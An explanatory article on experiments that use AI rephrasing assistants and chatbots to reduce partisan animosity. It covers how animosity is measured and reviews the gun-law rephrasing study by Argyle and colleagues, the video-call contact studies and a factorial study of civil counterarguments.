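# Experiments using chatbots and AI rephrasing to reduce partisan animosity

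## What is partisan animosity, and how do experiments measure it?

Partisan animosity is dislike and distrust of people who support the opposing political party. It has grown in the United States since the late 1970s. *Interventions to reduce partisan animosity* (Hartman, Blakey and colleagues, 2022) counts hundreds of organizations and research programmes that work to reduce it. Many try to get Democrats and Republicans to talk to one another. Since 2022, researchers have also tested whether AI can help. In some experiments, a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, suggests gentler wording while two political opponents write to each other. In others, a partisan talks with the model itself, which may speak for the other party or argue for a middle position.

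### Dislike and disagreement

Hartman and colleagues define partisan animosity as negative thoughts, feelings or behaviours toward a political outgroup, a group that a person does not belong to. Their definition excludes people's feelings about their own side and their views on policy. Researchers call the distance between people's political views issue polarization or ideological polarization. Hartman and colleagues do not think this distance is necessarily harmful, since a democracy works better when voters can tell the parties apart.

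Dislike and disagreement often occur together, but either can occur without the other. The University of Arizona's *Party Attitudes*, a web page on survey trends, points out that two people can hold nearly the same position on taxes or immigration and still think each other selfish or untrustworthy. People can also argue bitterly about abortion and remain friends. An experiment can therefore lower animosity without changing anyone's policy attitudes (their own positions on issues), so most of the studies measure the two separately.

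### The survey questions

Experiments usually measure partisan animosity with a feeling thermometer, on which a person rates a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Under the instructions in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey, a rating above 50 means the respondent feels favourable toward the group, below 50 means they do not care much for it, and 50 means neither. Out-party warmth is the rating a person gives to supporters of the opposing party.

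The average rating of the other party in ANES interviews fell from 48 in 1978, close to indifference, to 26 in 2024, according to Good Authority's *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025). People who fill in the survey without an interviewer give ratings 6 to 8 points lower. Ratings of one's own party hardly changed, from 70.7 in 1978 to 70.1 in 2024, according to the University of Arizona page.

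A rating of 26 indicates coolness, and Good Authority warns against interpreting it as hatred. Druckman and Levendusky found that people rate an opposing party and its politicians more coldly than they rate its voters. Campos and Federico (2025), in *A New Measure of Affective Polarization*, treat this as a serious problem for the standard question. ANES asked about "Democrats" and "Republicans" until 1982 and about the two parties afterwards, so some of the fall in ratings since 1978 may come from the change of wording.

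Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party's supporters and toward the other party's:

affective polarization = own-party warmth − out-party warmth

The difference between a person's ratings of the two sides can fall because they rate the other side higher or their own side lower. Suppose Anna and Ben both rate their own side at 75 and the other side at 25 before each takes part in an experiment.

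| | Own-party warmth | Out-party warmth | Affective polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, before | 75 | 25 | 50 |
| Anna, after | 75 | 35 | 40 |
| Ben, after | 65 | 25 | 40 |

Anna and Ben end with the same score, but only Anna thinks better of her opponents, while Ben just likes his own side less. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) found both patterns in a single experiment, depending on which chatbot people had talked to. A fall in affective polarization therefore doesn't prove that partisan animosity fell, so a reader needs both ratings as well as the gap between them.

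Campos and Federico think the thermometer gap misses too much. They propose nine questions about how alien the other party seems, how much people dislike and avoid its members, and how far they see their own partisanship as a matter of fundamental values. Most researchers still use the thermometer, which takes only two questions and allows comparison with decades of ANES data.

Conversation quality is how far a participant felt heard, understood and respected by their partner in one conversation. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) had Americans with opposing views on gun laws chat in pairs. They measured conversation quality with five items, including whether participants felt "heard and understood" by their partner. They also measured democratic reciprocity, the willingness to respect political opponents in general and let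 them argue their case. One item asked how far participants agreed that they respect the opinions of people who disagree with them on gun regulation. Either measure can rise without the other, because conversation quality concerns a single chat partner and reciprocity concerns everyone on the other side of the issue. Neither measures warmth, since a person can fully accept opponents' right to speak and still feel cold toward them.

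Perceived issue polarization is how far apart a person believes the two parties' supporters are on an issue. Kim and colleagues asked participants to place each party's supporters on a scale from 0 to 100 and took the difference, so someone who puts Democrats at 85 and Republicans at 20 scores 65. People are often badly wrong about the other side. Hartman and colleagues cite a study in which Democrats guessed that 38% of Republicans earn over $250,000 a year (the true share was 2%) and Republicans guessed that 30% of Democrats are atheist or agnostic (the true share was 8%). A conversation might correct such mistakes without changing the participant's own views.

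### Random assignment, controls and effect sizes

Researchers assign the treatment at random so that the groups are similar on average in everything else. If the groups later differ by more than chance can explain, the treatment must be the cause. People who talk with political opponents may well feel warmer toward them than people who don't, but without random assignment, researchers couldn't tell whether the conversations made people warmer or warmer people were more willing to talk.

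The control condition is what the comparison group does in place of the treatment, and it determines what the comparison can show. One experiment in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) used two controls. The treatment group talked with a chatbot that spoke for the other party, while some control participants debated cats and dogs with a chatbot and others played the video game Space Invaders. If the treatment group ends up warmer toward the other party than the cats-and-dogs group, the pleasure of chatting with a machine cannot explain the difference. The Space Invaders group lets researchers check whether chatting has any effect of its own.

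Preregistration means that researchers file their hypotheses and analysis plan before they see the results. Without it, a team that measured twenty outcomes could report only the one that changed. By convention, a result is statistically significant (p < 0.05) if a treatment with no effect would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. Twenty tests of an ineffective treatment will produce about one false positive on average, so careful researchers correct for the number of tests they run. Many also report a 95% confidence interval, the range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well.

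Studies use different scales, so they often express effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation is a measure of how widely individual answers spread around the average. Suppose that out-party warmth averages 36 in the treatment group and 30 in the control group, with a standard deviation of 20:

d = (36 − 30) / 20 = 0.3

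Thermometer ratings spread about that widely. In the three-group experiment by Lira Luttges and colleagues, the standard deviations were between 18.5 and 22.3 degrees. A d of 0.3 is therefore roughly six degrees, and the groups still overlap a great deal. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the treatment group would be warmer than a random person from the control group about 58% of the time. Values of d are not always comparable across studies, because researchers who measure the same people before and after a conversation sometimes divide by the standard deviation of the individual changes. That is usually smaller, so the same six degrees produces a larger d.

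### Contact between human opponents

Many of these experiments draw on intergroup contact theory, which holds that meeting members of another group under good conditions reduces prejudice against it. The psychologist Gordon Allport named four such conditions in 1954: equal status, cooperation, common goals and the support of authorities. Lira Luttges and colleagues describe a later analysis of more than 500 effects, which found that contact works by teaching people about the other group, making them less anxious about dealing with it, and increasing their empathy for its members. Anxiety and empathy mattered more than knowledge.

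It was unclear whether any of this applied to political parties. Santoro and Broockman (2022) observe in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization* that most research on contact concerned majority and minority groups, and that few studies had both assigned contact at random and followed people for long. Two strangers from rival parties have no obvious common goal, and their conversation could easily turn unpleasant and increase their animosity.

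Santoro and Broockman tested this in 2021 by pairing Democrats with Republicans on video calls, without moderators or training. For their first experiment they recruited people through two online marketplaces for paid survey work, and 478 got as far as a conversation. Every pair discussed what their perfect day would look like. The only thing that varied was whether the website told the two that they supported different parties. This is an unusually strict control, because the people who weren't told also had a friendly talk of about twelve minutes with a supporter of the other party.

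Participants who knew rated the other party's voters 9 degrees warmer than the control group did (d = 0.34). Santoro and Broockman equate this with undoing more than two decades of rising animosity. These participants also thought the other party's voters had more respect for people like them (d = 0.45). Their warmth toward their own party's voters did not change, so their shift was like Anna's rather than Ben's.

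When the researchers surveyed the participants again about three months later, the difference in warmth was gone (d = −0.02), and so was the gain in perceived respect. They had expected something like this, because a chat about a perfect day gives people little new information to think about, and afterwards they return to the social surroundings in which their animosity grew.

The second experiment, with 338 people recruited through Facebook advertisements, added two political topics. Some pairs discussed what each person liked about their own party, and others discussed what each disliked about the opposing party. The perfect-day conversation again raised out-party warmth (d = 0.41), but neither political topic had a statistically significant effect. The two political groups combined were significantly less warm toward the out-party than the perfect-day group. People who had praised their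 own party also felt much less listened to than the control group (d = −0.67).

Conversations in which people criticized the other party ran longest, with a median of 17.9 minutes, compared with 13.6 minutes for conversations about a perfect day. The participants in them afterwards attached more importance to dialogue across party lines (d = 0.37). The researchers listened to some of the recordings and heard many participants agree with complaints about their own party. The estimated effect on warmth was small and far from significant (d = 0.15), but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect.

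The evidence that opponents should avoid disagreement is weaker than it seems. Unlike the perfect day topic, the political topics both invited disagreement and kept party identity in view, and Santoro and Broockman concede that they cannot fully separate the two. They also deliberately avoided single issues, on which Democrats and Republicans often agree more than they expect. A conversation about gun laws or immigration, which several of the AI experiments use, might go differently.

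Many people who want to reduce animosity hope that it will also improve what Santoro and Broockman call democratic accountability, meaning roughly that voters hold their own party's politicians to account and do not excuse them out of loyalty. (Democratic reciprocity is something else, since it concerns respect for fellow citizens who disagree.) The first experiment included nine outcomes of this kind. Among other things, the researchers asked:

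- whether participants would vote for a candidate of the other party who shared their views on guns and abortion over one of their own party who did not
- whether they would still vote for politicians of their own party who broke democratic norms, for example by ignoring rulings from the other party's judges
- whether they thought better of a legislator who often voted with the other side

The conversation had no reliable effect on any of the nine measures, even immediately afterwards, when warmth toward opposing voters was 9 degrees higher. Warmth toward the other party's politicians came closest, with p = 0.039 before correction for the number of tests and 0.377 after. Santoro and Broockman suspect that greater warmth toward opposing voters did not change these measures because people did not also feel warmer toward opposing politicians, who are the ones they vote for or against. The second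 experiment had similar results, except that people attached more importance to dialogue after criticizing the other party.

### Why researchers turned to AI

The calls were hard to arrange, even though all of these participants had agreed to a video call with a stranger. Of the 986 people who entered the conversation stage of the first experiment, fewer than half ended up in a conversation. For the rest, no opponent arrived in time or the technology failed. A trained moderator might help people through a real disagreement, but Argyle and colleagues note that programmes with moderators and instructors reach only a tiny fraction of those who have divisive conversations every day. Many partisans also avoid such conversations altogether.

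A language model could in principle make up for both the missing moderator and the missing opponent. It is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict the next word, and it writes replies by predicting one word after another. Researchers steer it with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts and participants normally don't see. For example, Lira Luttges and colleagues instructed OpenAI's model GPT-4o to answer as a typical member of the opposing party, but did not script its positions.

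Kim and colleagues also argue for chatbots on methodological grounds, because researchers can give a chatbot any combination of party and opinion. A human from the other party usually disagrees as well, so it is hard to tell whether the party label or the disagreement caused an effect. The earlier experiment by Argyle and colleagues instead used a model to moderate conversations between two human opponents.

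## Does an AI assistant that rephrases messages improve talks between political opponents?

A rephrasing assistant is a language model that suggests other wordings of a message before its author sends it. Most of the evidence on whether it helps political opponents comes from one American experiment on gun laws. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, found that people thought better of a conversation when their partner had such an assistant. Afterwards they were slightly more willing to respect opponents in general. Their views on gun laws changed no more than in conversations without the assistant.

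The team first released the study as a preprint, *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2023), which includes the full instructions to the model and detailed tables for each outcome. The preprint uses slightly different measures, so its figures do not always match the published ones.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers recruited a nationally diverse sample through a survey firm in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. About 52% of participants were Republicans and 40% were Democrats. For the 1,574 people in the analysis, the experiment went like this:

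1. Each participant filled in a short survey, which ended by asking whether American gun laws should be stricter, were about right, or should be less strict.
2. The chat software paired a person who wanted stricter laws with a person who had given either of the other answers. About a quarter of people found no partner within roughly five minutes, and the main analysis leaves them out.
3. The software assigned each pair at random to talk with or without the assistant. In pairs with the assistant, only one of the two partners received it.
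4. Both partners wrote a short statement of their position for the other to read. The person with the assistant then went through a brief tutorial.
5. In every other turn, the software held back that person's first message of more than four words. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, produced three rewrites, which appeared in random order. The author could send one of them, edit any version, or send the original.
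6. The conversation was meant to last until the assisted person had seen four sets of rewrites. Pairs without the assistant were meant to talk for the same length of time.
7. Both partners filled in a second survey about the conversation, their opponents and gun laws.

The final sample included 521 people who had the assistant, 523 whose partner used it, and a control group of 530 who talked without it.

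The four-word minimum kept the model from rewriting replies like "Yes" or "OK". The software otherwise ignored a message's content, so friendly remarks and insults brought up the same window. In Duke Today's *Bridging Political Divides With Artificial Intelligence*, the sociologist Christopher Bail, one of the researchers, explained that they designed the tool to put conversations on a better course from the start, rather than to rescue people who were already fighting.

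The people in each pair disagreed about guns but did not necessarily support different parties. A Republican who wanted stricter laws could be paired with a Republican who thought the laws were about right. Some of these disagreements must also have been mild, since "about right" is not far from "a little stricter". The researchers grouped the "about right" and "less strict" answers because surveys suggested that together they covered roughly half of Americans.

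### One message, three rewrites

The assistant used three techniques from research on listening and conflict resolution. Restatement repeats the other person's main point to show that the sender has heard it. Validation affirms that the other person's view is legitimate, without agreeing with it. Politeness only softens the language.

For each technique, GPT-3 received instructions and three example conversations about guns, each with a rewrite, followed by the last three turns of the real conversation and the message to rewrite. Language models tend to continue patterns, so GPT-3 produced a rewrite in the style of the examples. Researchers call this few-shot learning because the model learns the task from a few examples, without further training.

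One example shows how the techniques differ. A supporter of gun control argues that places with more guns have more violence, and that guns make nobody safer or freer. Her opponent begins his reply with "You communist!" and then writes that guns are an important part of his life as an American, and that he feels "a million x safer" with his gun.

| Technique | How the rewrite begins | What follows |
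|---|---|---|
| Politeness | Without "You communist!" | The rest of his message, unchanged |
| Validation | "Thank you for telling me that." | A new sentence about caring for safety too, then his original points |
| Restatement | "I can see that you care about the safety of our country" | The same new sentence and his original points |

These rewrites come from the instructions to GPT-3, and no participant sent them. They show that it is hard to change a message's tone without changing its content. The instructions prohibited adding information, yet in two of the three rewrites the man says he cares about being safe "too", which he never wrote. The restatement is also generous, since his opponent had made a claim about guns and violence and had not mentioned the country's safety.

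In another example, a gun control supporter asks whether her opponent is willing to let innocent children suffer for his gun. The validating rewrite replaces this accusation with her own view that having fewer guns would be worth it if that prevented school shootings. Even the polite examples are not always gentle, and one corrects an opponent with the words "You probably didn't know, but".

When a message has no argument to preserve, the model supplies the content as well as the tone. For example, in a flow chart in the Duke Today article, GPT-3 intercepts the message "You are incredibly naive", and the restated version begins "I understand that you value guns".

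### Did the assistant change only the tone?

Argyle and colleagues report that participants accepted 1,798 of 2,742 suggestions, or about two-thirds. Of the accepted suggestions, 40% were polite rewrites, 30% restatements and 30% validations. According to the preprint, participants edited a suggestion only nine times, so they mostly sent either the model's exact wording or their own.

The two totals are probably twice the real numbers. Only 522 pairs had the assistant, and at four sets of rewrites per pair, they would have seen at most 2,088. The researchers also write that their analysis of tone covers all 899 messages that a rewrite replaced, which is exactly half of 1,798. They probably counted each suggestion once for each partner, which would not change the acceptance rate.

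To check the tone, the researchers compared the 899 original messages with the rewrites that people sent instead. They used a program for measuring politeness to look for five features, including hedges, words of agreement and acknowledgement of the other person, and all five were more common in the rewrites.

The preprint includes more checks, with less uniform results. Of 19 features in another politeness measure, ten moved in the polite direction, two moved the other way and seven did not clearly change. Google's Perspective tool, which scores text for toxicity, scored the rewrites only 0.021 lower. Argyle and colleagues note that none of the conversations were very toxic to begin with, so there was little toxicity to remove. People in this experiment, who knew they were in a study and had agreed to talk to a stranger, behaved better than many people do on social media.

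To check whether rephrasing changed the topics of the messages, the researchers used a program that turns each message into a list of numbers, so that messages with similar meanings have similar numbers. They sorted the messages into clusters such as background checks, school safety and mental health, and found practically no difference in how the originals and the rewrites were spread across the clusters (p = 1.00).

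This shows that the assistant did not change the subject, but not that it kept the arguments the same. If it conceded half of the sender's point about background checks, the message would still be about background checks. To find out how often that happened, someone would have to compare the original messages with the rewrites and judge whether the position had softened.

### What changed for each partner

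People who received the reworded messages benefited most. When the assistant had made at least one suggestion to their partner, they rated conversation quality 4 percentage points higher than the control group did. Their democratic reciprocity, or respect for opponents in general, was 2.5 points higher. Among people in full-length conversations, the difference in reciprocity was about 6 points.

The preprint reports results for individual questions about conversation quality. In the whole sample, people whose partner had the assistant scored 0.68 out of 1 on feeling heard and understood, compared with 0.63 in the control group. They also felt more able to communicate their values and beliefs (0.80 against 0.76). But they found the conversation no less stressful, and they were hardly less likely to call their partner disrespectful. The control group already scored 0.84 on a scale where 1 means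 no disrespect at all, so there was little disrespect for the assistant to prevent. The assistant seems to have helped by making people feel heard.

The researchers had predicted that both partners would feel better understood, but the person with the assistant did not. This makes sense because that person sent validating messages but received ordinary ones. People with the assistant did report more democratic reciprocity than the control group, about as much as their partners did, although this result is less certain, as the next part explains.

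The experiment was not designed to explain why people respected their opponents more after sending polite messages that a machine had written. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) draws on research that offers one possible explanation: what people say can affect what they later believe, because they want to be consistent or because they learn about themselves from their own behaviour. Someone who has just sent "I can see why you want this" may come to think the other side has reasons for its view.

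It is also unclear what helped the partners. Unlike the control group, who saw no pop-up window, people with the assistant had access to better wording and had to stop and think before sending a message. A stricter control might have offered rewrites that only corrected spelling. The experiment also cannot show which technique worked best, because every window offered all three and the sender chose among them.

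The assistant may also have improved messages that it did not rewrite. In the preprint, the researchers excluded accepted rewrites and compared the remaining messages before and after the assistant first intervened. Toxicity, threats, insults and attacks on identity all fell. In control conversations, none of these changed significantly between the first four messages and the rest. The researchers tested the change within each group but not whether the two changes differed, which weakens the comparison.

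### The problem of people who left early

Of the participants, 698 (44%) were in conversations that reached full length. In the others, one partner left before the assistant had made all four suggestions, sometimes before it had made any. Nearly all participants in these shorter conversations still filled in the second survey, so the researchers had to decide which groups to compare.

The safest method compares people by the group they were assigned to, whether or not they saw a suggestion. Researchers call the result the intent-to-treat effect. This keeps the randomly assigned groups intact, but the effect looks smaller because many people counted as treated received little or no treatment.

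Argyle and colleagues therefore also compared people in conversations of similar length. They counted the points in control conversations at which the assistant would have stepped in, then compared people whose partner had seen at least two sets of rewrites with control participants whose conversations had reached at least two such points. The table shows the preprint's results in points on a 100-point scale. Divisiveness is an index of negative attitudes toward opponents on gun laws, so a negative number is an improvement.

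| Sets of rewrites seen, or due in a control conversation | People | Conversation quality, partner of assisted person | Divisiveness, partner of assisted person | Divisiveness, assisted person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number, including none | 1,571 | +2 | −2 | −1 |
| At least 1 | 1,370 | +4 | −3* | −1 |
| At least 2 | 1,016 | +2 | −4* | −3* |
| At least 3 | 839 | +2 | −6* | −4* |
| At least 4 | 697 | +3 | −7* | −4* |

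Each number is the difference from the control group. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference in divisiveness. The differences in conversation quality come from rounded averages, so they could be off by a point.

In the whole sample, the effects were small. The difference in conversation quality had a Cohen's d of about 0.1 and was not quite significant in the researchers' statistical model (p = 0.07). The effect on divisiveness was not significant either. In full-length conversations, the difference in divisiveness for partners had a d of nearly 0.4.

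The comparison by length depends on the assumption that the assistant did not affect who stayed. Suppose its pop-up windows annoyed some impatient people into leaving. Full-length conversations would then include a higher share of patient people in the treatment group than in the control group. If patient people respect their opponents more anyway, the treatment group would show more respect even if the rephrasing had no effect.

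Argyle and colleagues looked for signs that the assistant affected who stayed in the conversations and found none. Conversations lasted about as long with the assistant as without it. In the preprint, 44% of control participants and 45% of the others reached full length. The two groups also stayed similar in age, education and other characteristics as the conversations got longer. These results are reassuring but not proof, because the assistant could have driven some people away and kept an equal number of different people talking. The researchers acknowledge that the groups might differ in ways they did not measure.

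Even if the assumption holds, the table does not show that more suggestions cause a larger effect. The researchers randomly assigned who got the assistant, but not how many suggestions each person received. People who stay for a long conversation about guns with an opponent differ from people who leave. In the control group, which had no assistant, conversation quality was 0.71 in the whole sample and 0.77 in full-length conversations. The assistant might also work better on people who stay. The preprint describes the growth in the effects as strikingly linear. This is fair for divisiveness, but the averages for conversation quality do not grow steadily.

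Fresh and Shin illustrate the general problem with a therapist and an internet troll who join a study and talk to the same rude chatbot. The therapist calms the conversation down, while the troll makes it worse. Both are in the same condition, but their conversations differ because of the kind of people they are. Fresh and Shin conclude that random assignment reveals the effect of being assigned to a type of conversation, and that learning the effect of the conversation people actually had requires further assumptions. In the gun experiment, random assignment alone shows the effect of offering one partner an assistant, but not what four suggestions would do for a person who left after one.

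The preprint includes another method, which relies mainly on random assignment and scales up the effect in the whole sample. If the assistant raised the average by 2 points, but only 44% of people got the full treatment and the rest got no benefit, the effect on that 44% must have been about 4.5 points. Using a model that also adjusts for education, party and other characteristics, the researchers estimate that the effect on partners was 6 points for both conversation quality (p = 0.02) and divisiveness (p = 0.04).

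These are upper limits, because people who saw two or three sets of rewrites probably benefited somewhat. If seeing one set counts as the full treatment, the estimates fall to 3 points for conversation quality and 2 for divisiveness, and the effect on divisiveness is no longer significant. For people who had the assistant themselves, this method shows no significant effect on either measure, so the evidence for their gain in reciprocity depends on the comparison by length. The partners' gain in conversation quality is better supported because it appears with every method, though it is only marginally significant in the whole sample.

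Effects were also larger in conversations that began with the most disagreement, where people most need the help. But Argyle and colleagues warn that this is weaker evidence of causation than their main results.

### Did people feel warmer toward the other party?

The researchers used feeling thermometers to measure how warmly participants felt toward people who agreed and disagreed with them about gun policy, not toward Democrats and Republicans. An effect on these ratings might carry over to the parties, since gun laws divide them sharply, but nobody tested this.

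The researchers subtracted one thermometer rating from the other and used the gap as part of the divisiveness index. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap in the whole sample was 0.34 for people whose partner had the assistant and 0.36 for the control group, a difference that chance could easily produce. In full-length conversations, the difference between the groups was 0.08 and significant (p < 0.01), but it was not quite significant (p = 0.08) with the method that scales up the whole-sample effect.

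The preprint does not report the two ratings separately, so people may have felt warmer toward their opponents, like Anna in the earlier example, or cooler toward their own side, like Ben. In the published article, the team replaced the index with a four-question measure of democratic reciprocity, with no thermometer rating. They describe greater reciprocity as a possible first step toward less partisan animosity, but do not claim to have reduced animosity.

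### Why a null result on gun policy was good news

The team did not want to change anyone's mind about guns. A company or government that could shift political opinions by rewording private messages would have a worrying kind of power. The team therefore predicted that the assistant would not affect policy attitudes. They asked the same questions before and after the conversation, including whether to ban assault-style weapons, let teachers carry guns, and allow police to temporarily take guns from dangerous people.

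The researchers measured how far each person's answers moved in either direction. A simple average of the answers would have been misleading because each pair had one person on each side, so if both moved toward the middle by the same amount, the average would not change.

On a scale where 1 is a complete reversal, the control group moved by 0.09 on average. People with the assistant and people whose partner had it each moved by 0.08. Each group had more than 500 people, so the experiment would probably have detected an extra movement of 0.02. Some of the movement in all three groups is presumably noise, since people don't always answer the same question the same way twice.

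The assistant did not make either partner more persuasive on average, at least within one short conversation. But GPT-3 was instructed to keep each participant's position unchanged, so this result does not show that language models can't persuade. The same team later studied chatbots that do try to persuade people. Participants accepted two-thirds of the assistant's suggestions, almost always without editing them, so they might not notice if a less scrupulous designer gave it different instructions.

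### What participants knew, and what has happened since

The consent form told all participants that some people might receive suggestions about their messages. Neither the form nor the tutorial mentioned AI. Participants whose partner had the assistant did not see the tutorial, so they could not know that their own partner was getting help. Few of them probably suspected a language model, since ChatGPT did not exist yet.

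Rephrasing may help less outside a study, where people might know that their partner has an AI assistant. "I appreciate that you shared that with me" may make a person feel heard because they believe the other person meant it. If they know that a machine may have written it, they might feel nothing, or feel deceived. In the preprint, Argyle and colleagues suggest that the benefit may occur only for people who are unaware of the model, and they expect that distrust of AI could make people resist the tool if it became widely known. The experiment can't show whether awareness removes the benefit, because no group of participants learned that their partners had an AI assistant.

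A limited search of preprints found no replication of the experiment and no later study that used a newer model in the same role. In many later experiments, including those by Lira Luttges and colleagues, people talk with the model itself. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), the AI was either a debater that kept trying to win or a discussion partner that looked for common ground.

The evidence for rephrasing assistants in live political conversation therefore comes largely from a single experiment, which covered one topic and used GPT-3, a model now several generations old. Its effects had disappeared when the team surveyed participants again almost three months later. A current model would probably produce more natural rewrites, but people have since had years to get used to chatbot text, and a partner who receives a perfectly validating message today may well guess that AI helped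 write it.

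## Does a more civil message change the reply, or the views behind it?

A respectful message that offers evidence gets a better reply than a rude and angry one, but it does not seem to change more minds. The main evidence comes from *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* (Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen, 2025), an experiment with about 3,300 Americans and Britons. The researchers varied four features of a message separately and measured the effect of each, whereas the gun experiment by Argyle and colleagues could not show which kind of rewrite helped.

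### A counterargument in four parts

The researchers recruited participants in July and August 2023 through Prolific, an online platform for paid survey work. All of them supported a major party: the Democrats or Republicans in the United States, Labour or the Conservatives in the United Kingdom. The experiment had four steps:

1. Participants imagined writing a social media post about a political issue that mattered to them. They typed their position and their reasons. Abortion, healthcare and immigration were common choices.
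2. GPT-4 wrote a counterargument to that position, which appeared as a comment from another social media user. The user was fictitious.
3. Participants typed a reply.
4. They answered questions about the issue, the people who disagree with them on it, the two parties and the user.

Each counterargument had four parts, and the software chose a version of each part at random.

| Part | Possible versions |
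|---|---|
| Tone | Respectful disagreement ("with respect"), or sarcasm and ridicule ("Utter nonsense") |
| Party | A statement that the participant is wrong, from a supporter of the same party, a supporter of the other party, or someone who names no party |
| Justification | Facts or scientific evidence, or anger, frustration or sadness without an argument |
| Compromise | Open to further discussion, or doubtful that the two could ever agree |

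In this factorial design, every version of one part can occur with every version of the others, which makes 24 combinations. About half of the participants saw a respectful message and half saw a disrespectful one. Both halves saw roughly the same mix of evidence, party labels and offers to compromise, so only the tone can explain a systematic difference between their replies. The researchers could then regroup the same people by each of the other parts, such as justification. Each comparison used the whole sample, or two-thirds of it when comparing two party labels, even though only about 140 people saw any one combination.

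The method fails if one part of a message changes another. For example, a model that has to be rude and cite evidence in the same message might cite worse evidence. The researchers therefore wrote a separate prompt for each part, had GPT-4 produce one or two sentences at a time, and joined the pieces. In the samples they checked, the emotional versions contained no evidence, and false claims were rare.

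The comparison between evidence and emotion is harder to interpret because the emotional version gave no argument. Any benefit of the evidence version could come from the evidence itself or from giving participants a reason to respond to. Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues left out a neutral version because a bare "I disagree" would have given participants too little to answer. They note that an appeal to fairness or morality might have a different effect.

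### What counted as a good reply

Three people read the replies and coded them by hand. A high-quality reply had to meet three conditions:

- It gave a reason with a clear link to the participant's position, or it signalled a willingness to compromise.
- It was not disrespectful.
- It did not attack a party or its supporters.

Participants could meet this standard without conceding anything, or without giving any reason if they politely offered to look for a compromise. The coders agreed well, with scores of at least 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

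All four features affected the share of high-quality replies:

| Feature of the message | Compared with | Change in high-quality replies |
|---|---|---|
| Respectful tone | Disrespectful tone | +9 percentage points |
| Evidence | Emotion | +6 points |
| Willingness to compromise | Unwillingness | +5 points |
| No party named | Either party named | +4 to 5 points |

The effects did not differ significantly between the two countries and hardly varied with age, education or party. They were somewhat larger among people who rarely or never use social media.

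The researchers estimated the combined effect with a statistical model that adds up the separate effects. In this model, the share of high-quality replies roughly doubles, from 24% for a message with the worse version of every part to 47% for one with the better version of every part. They also compared only the people who had seen exactly those two combinations, and found shares of 29% among 148 people and 47% among 151, or 1.6 times as high. Because these groups are small, the true difference could be anywhere from 7 to 29 points, by a rough calculation.

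The King's College London press release *The key to better online debate* (2025) attributes the doubling to a respectful tone and willingness to compromise, but those two features account for only about 14 of the 23 points in the model. The nine points for tone also come from comparing open ridicule with explicit courtesy, so a rephrasing assistant would make less difference in conversations that are already fairly polite, as the gun conversations were.

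Surprisingly, participants wrote fewer high-quality replies to a supporter of their own party than to someone who named no party. But neither party label made a difference under a looser standard of quality that also accepted poorly explained reasons. Participants made more partisan attacks when replying to a supporter of the other party. Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that party matters less once people know what someone thinks about the issue.

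### Why the replies improved

Participants tended to answer disrespect with disrespect, evidence with reasons, and an offer to compromise with offers of their own. Evidence and willingness to compromise also each made replies less disrespectful, and willingness to compromise made people more likely to give at least some reason for their view.

In an exploratory analysis, evidence and willingness to compromise helped about as much in messages with ridicule as in respectful ones. But participants read one rude comment in a survey, which is much milder than a thread in which dozens of strangers insult each other. The University of Copenhagen's *How we can improve online political debates* (2025) therefore goes too far when it says these benefits hold up in toxic environments.

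The features probably worked in part by changing what participants thought of the other user. Participants thought a disrespectful user was less well informed and had a weaker argument, whether or not the argument included evidence. They thought a user who was willing to compromise was better informed, although the offer to compromise contained no information. Participants who thought the user was open-minded and argued well also wrote better replies. This last link is only a correlation, since the researchers could not assign opinions of the user at random. People who write thoughtful replies may also judge others more generously.

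### More openness, but no more persuasion

The researchers measured openness to other views by asking participants whether there are valid reasons to see their issue differently, whether opponents are less intelligent, and whether opponents don't know what they are talking about. Evidence and a respectful tone increased openness, but willingness to compromise and the party labels did not. The measure is close to democratic reciprocity, which also rose in the gun experiment.

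The researchers found no sign that participants became more curious. At the end of the survey, half of them clicked a link for more information about the issue, and none of the four features changed that share.

To measure policy attitudes on hundreds of issues, the researchers had GPT-4 summarize each participant's position in strong terms, with words like "must" or "in all circumstances". After the exchange, participants rated how far they agreed with the summary and how certain they were. The strong wording made changes easier to detect, because people could soften their views and still fully agree with a mild statement. None of the features affected agreement or certainty.

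A civil counterargument with evidence persuaded people no more than a rude, emotional one. Every participant received a counterargument, so this result does not show that counterarguments have no effect. The researchers cite other work in which arguments do change people's beliefs, and conclude that the presentation matters little.

The choice of issue may also have made persuasion harder. People wrote about the issues they cared about most, so they probably held firm views and had already heard the opposing case. Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that attitudes might shift more on issues people feel less strongly about, but point out that people probably argue most online about the issues they care about. Letting participants choose the issue is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Argyle and colleagues chose the topic themselves and also found no additional attitude change.

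Tone, evidence and willingness to compromise had no effect on affective polarization, which the researchers measured as the gap between participants' feelings toward the two parties, not toward the parties' supporters. The gap was smaller when the user claimed to support the participant's own party than when the user claimed to support the other party or named none. When someone from their own party tells them they are wrong, people may come to like the other party more, or they may just like their own party less, as Ben did in the earlier example.

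The same label also made people's positions on ten economic and cultural issues less extreme, which would be a surprising effect for a single comment about one issue. Neither result met the usual threshold for significance after a correction for the number of tests, so both may well be due to chance.

### Political comments on Reddit after ChatGPT's release

The participants in this experiment replied to a fictitious user in a survey, with no audience and no chance of an answer. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) studied real debate in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, analysing 6.9 million posts and comments from r/politics, the largest political forum on Reddit. They report that after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, comments became less hostile, while liberal and conservative users moved further apart ideologically.

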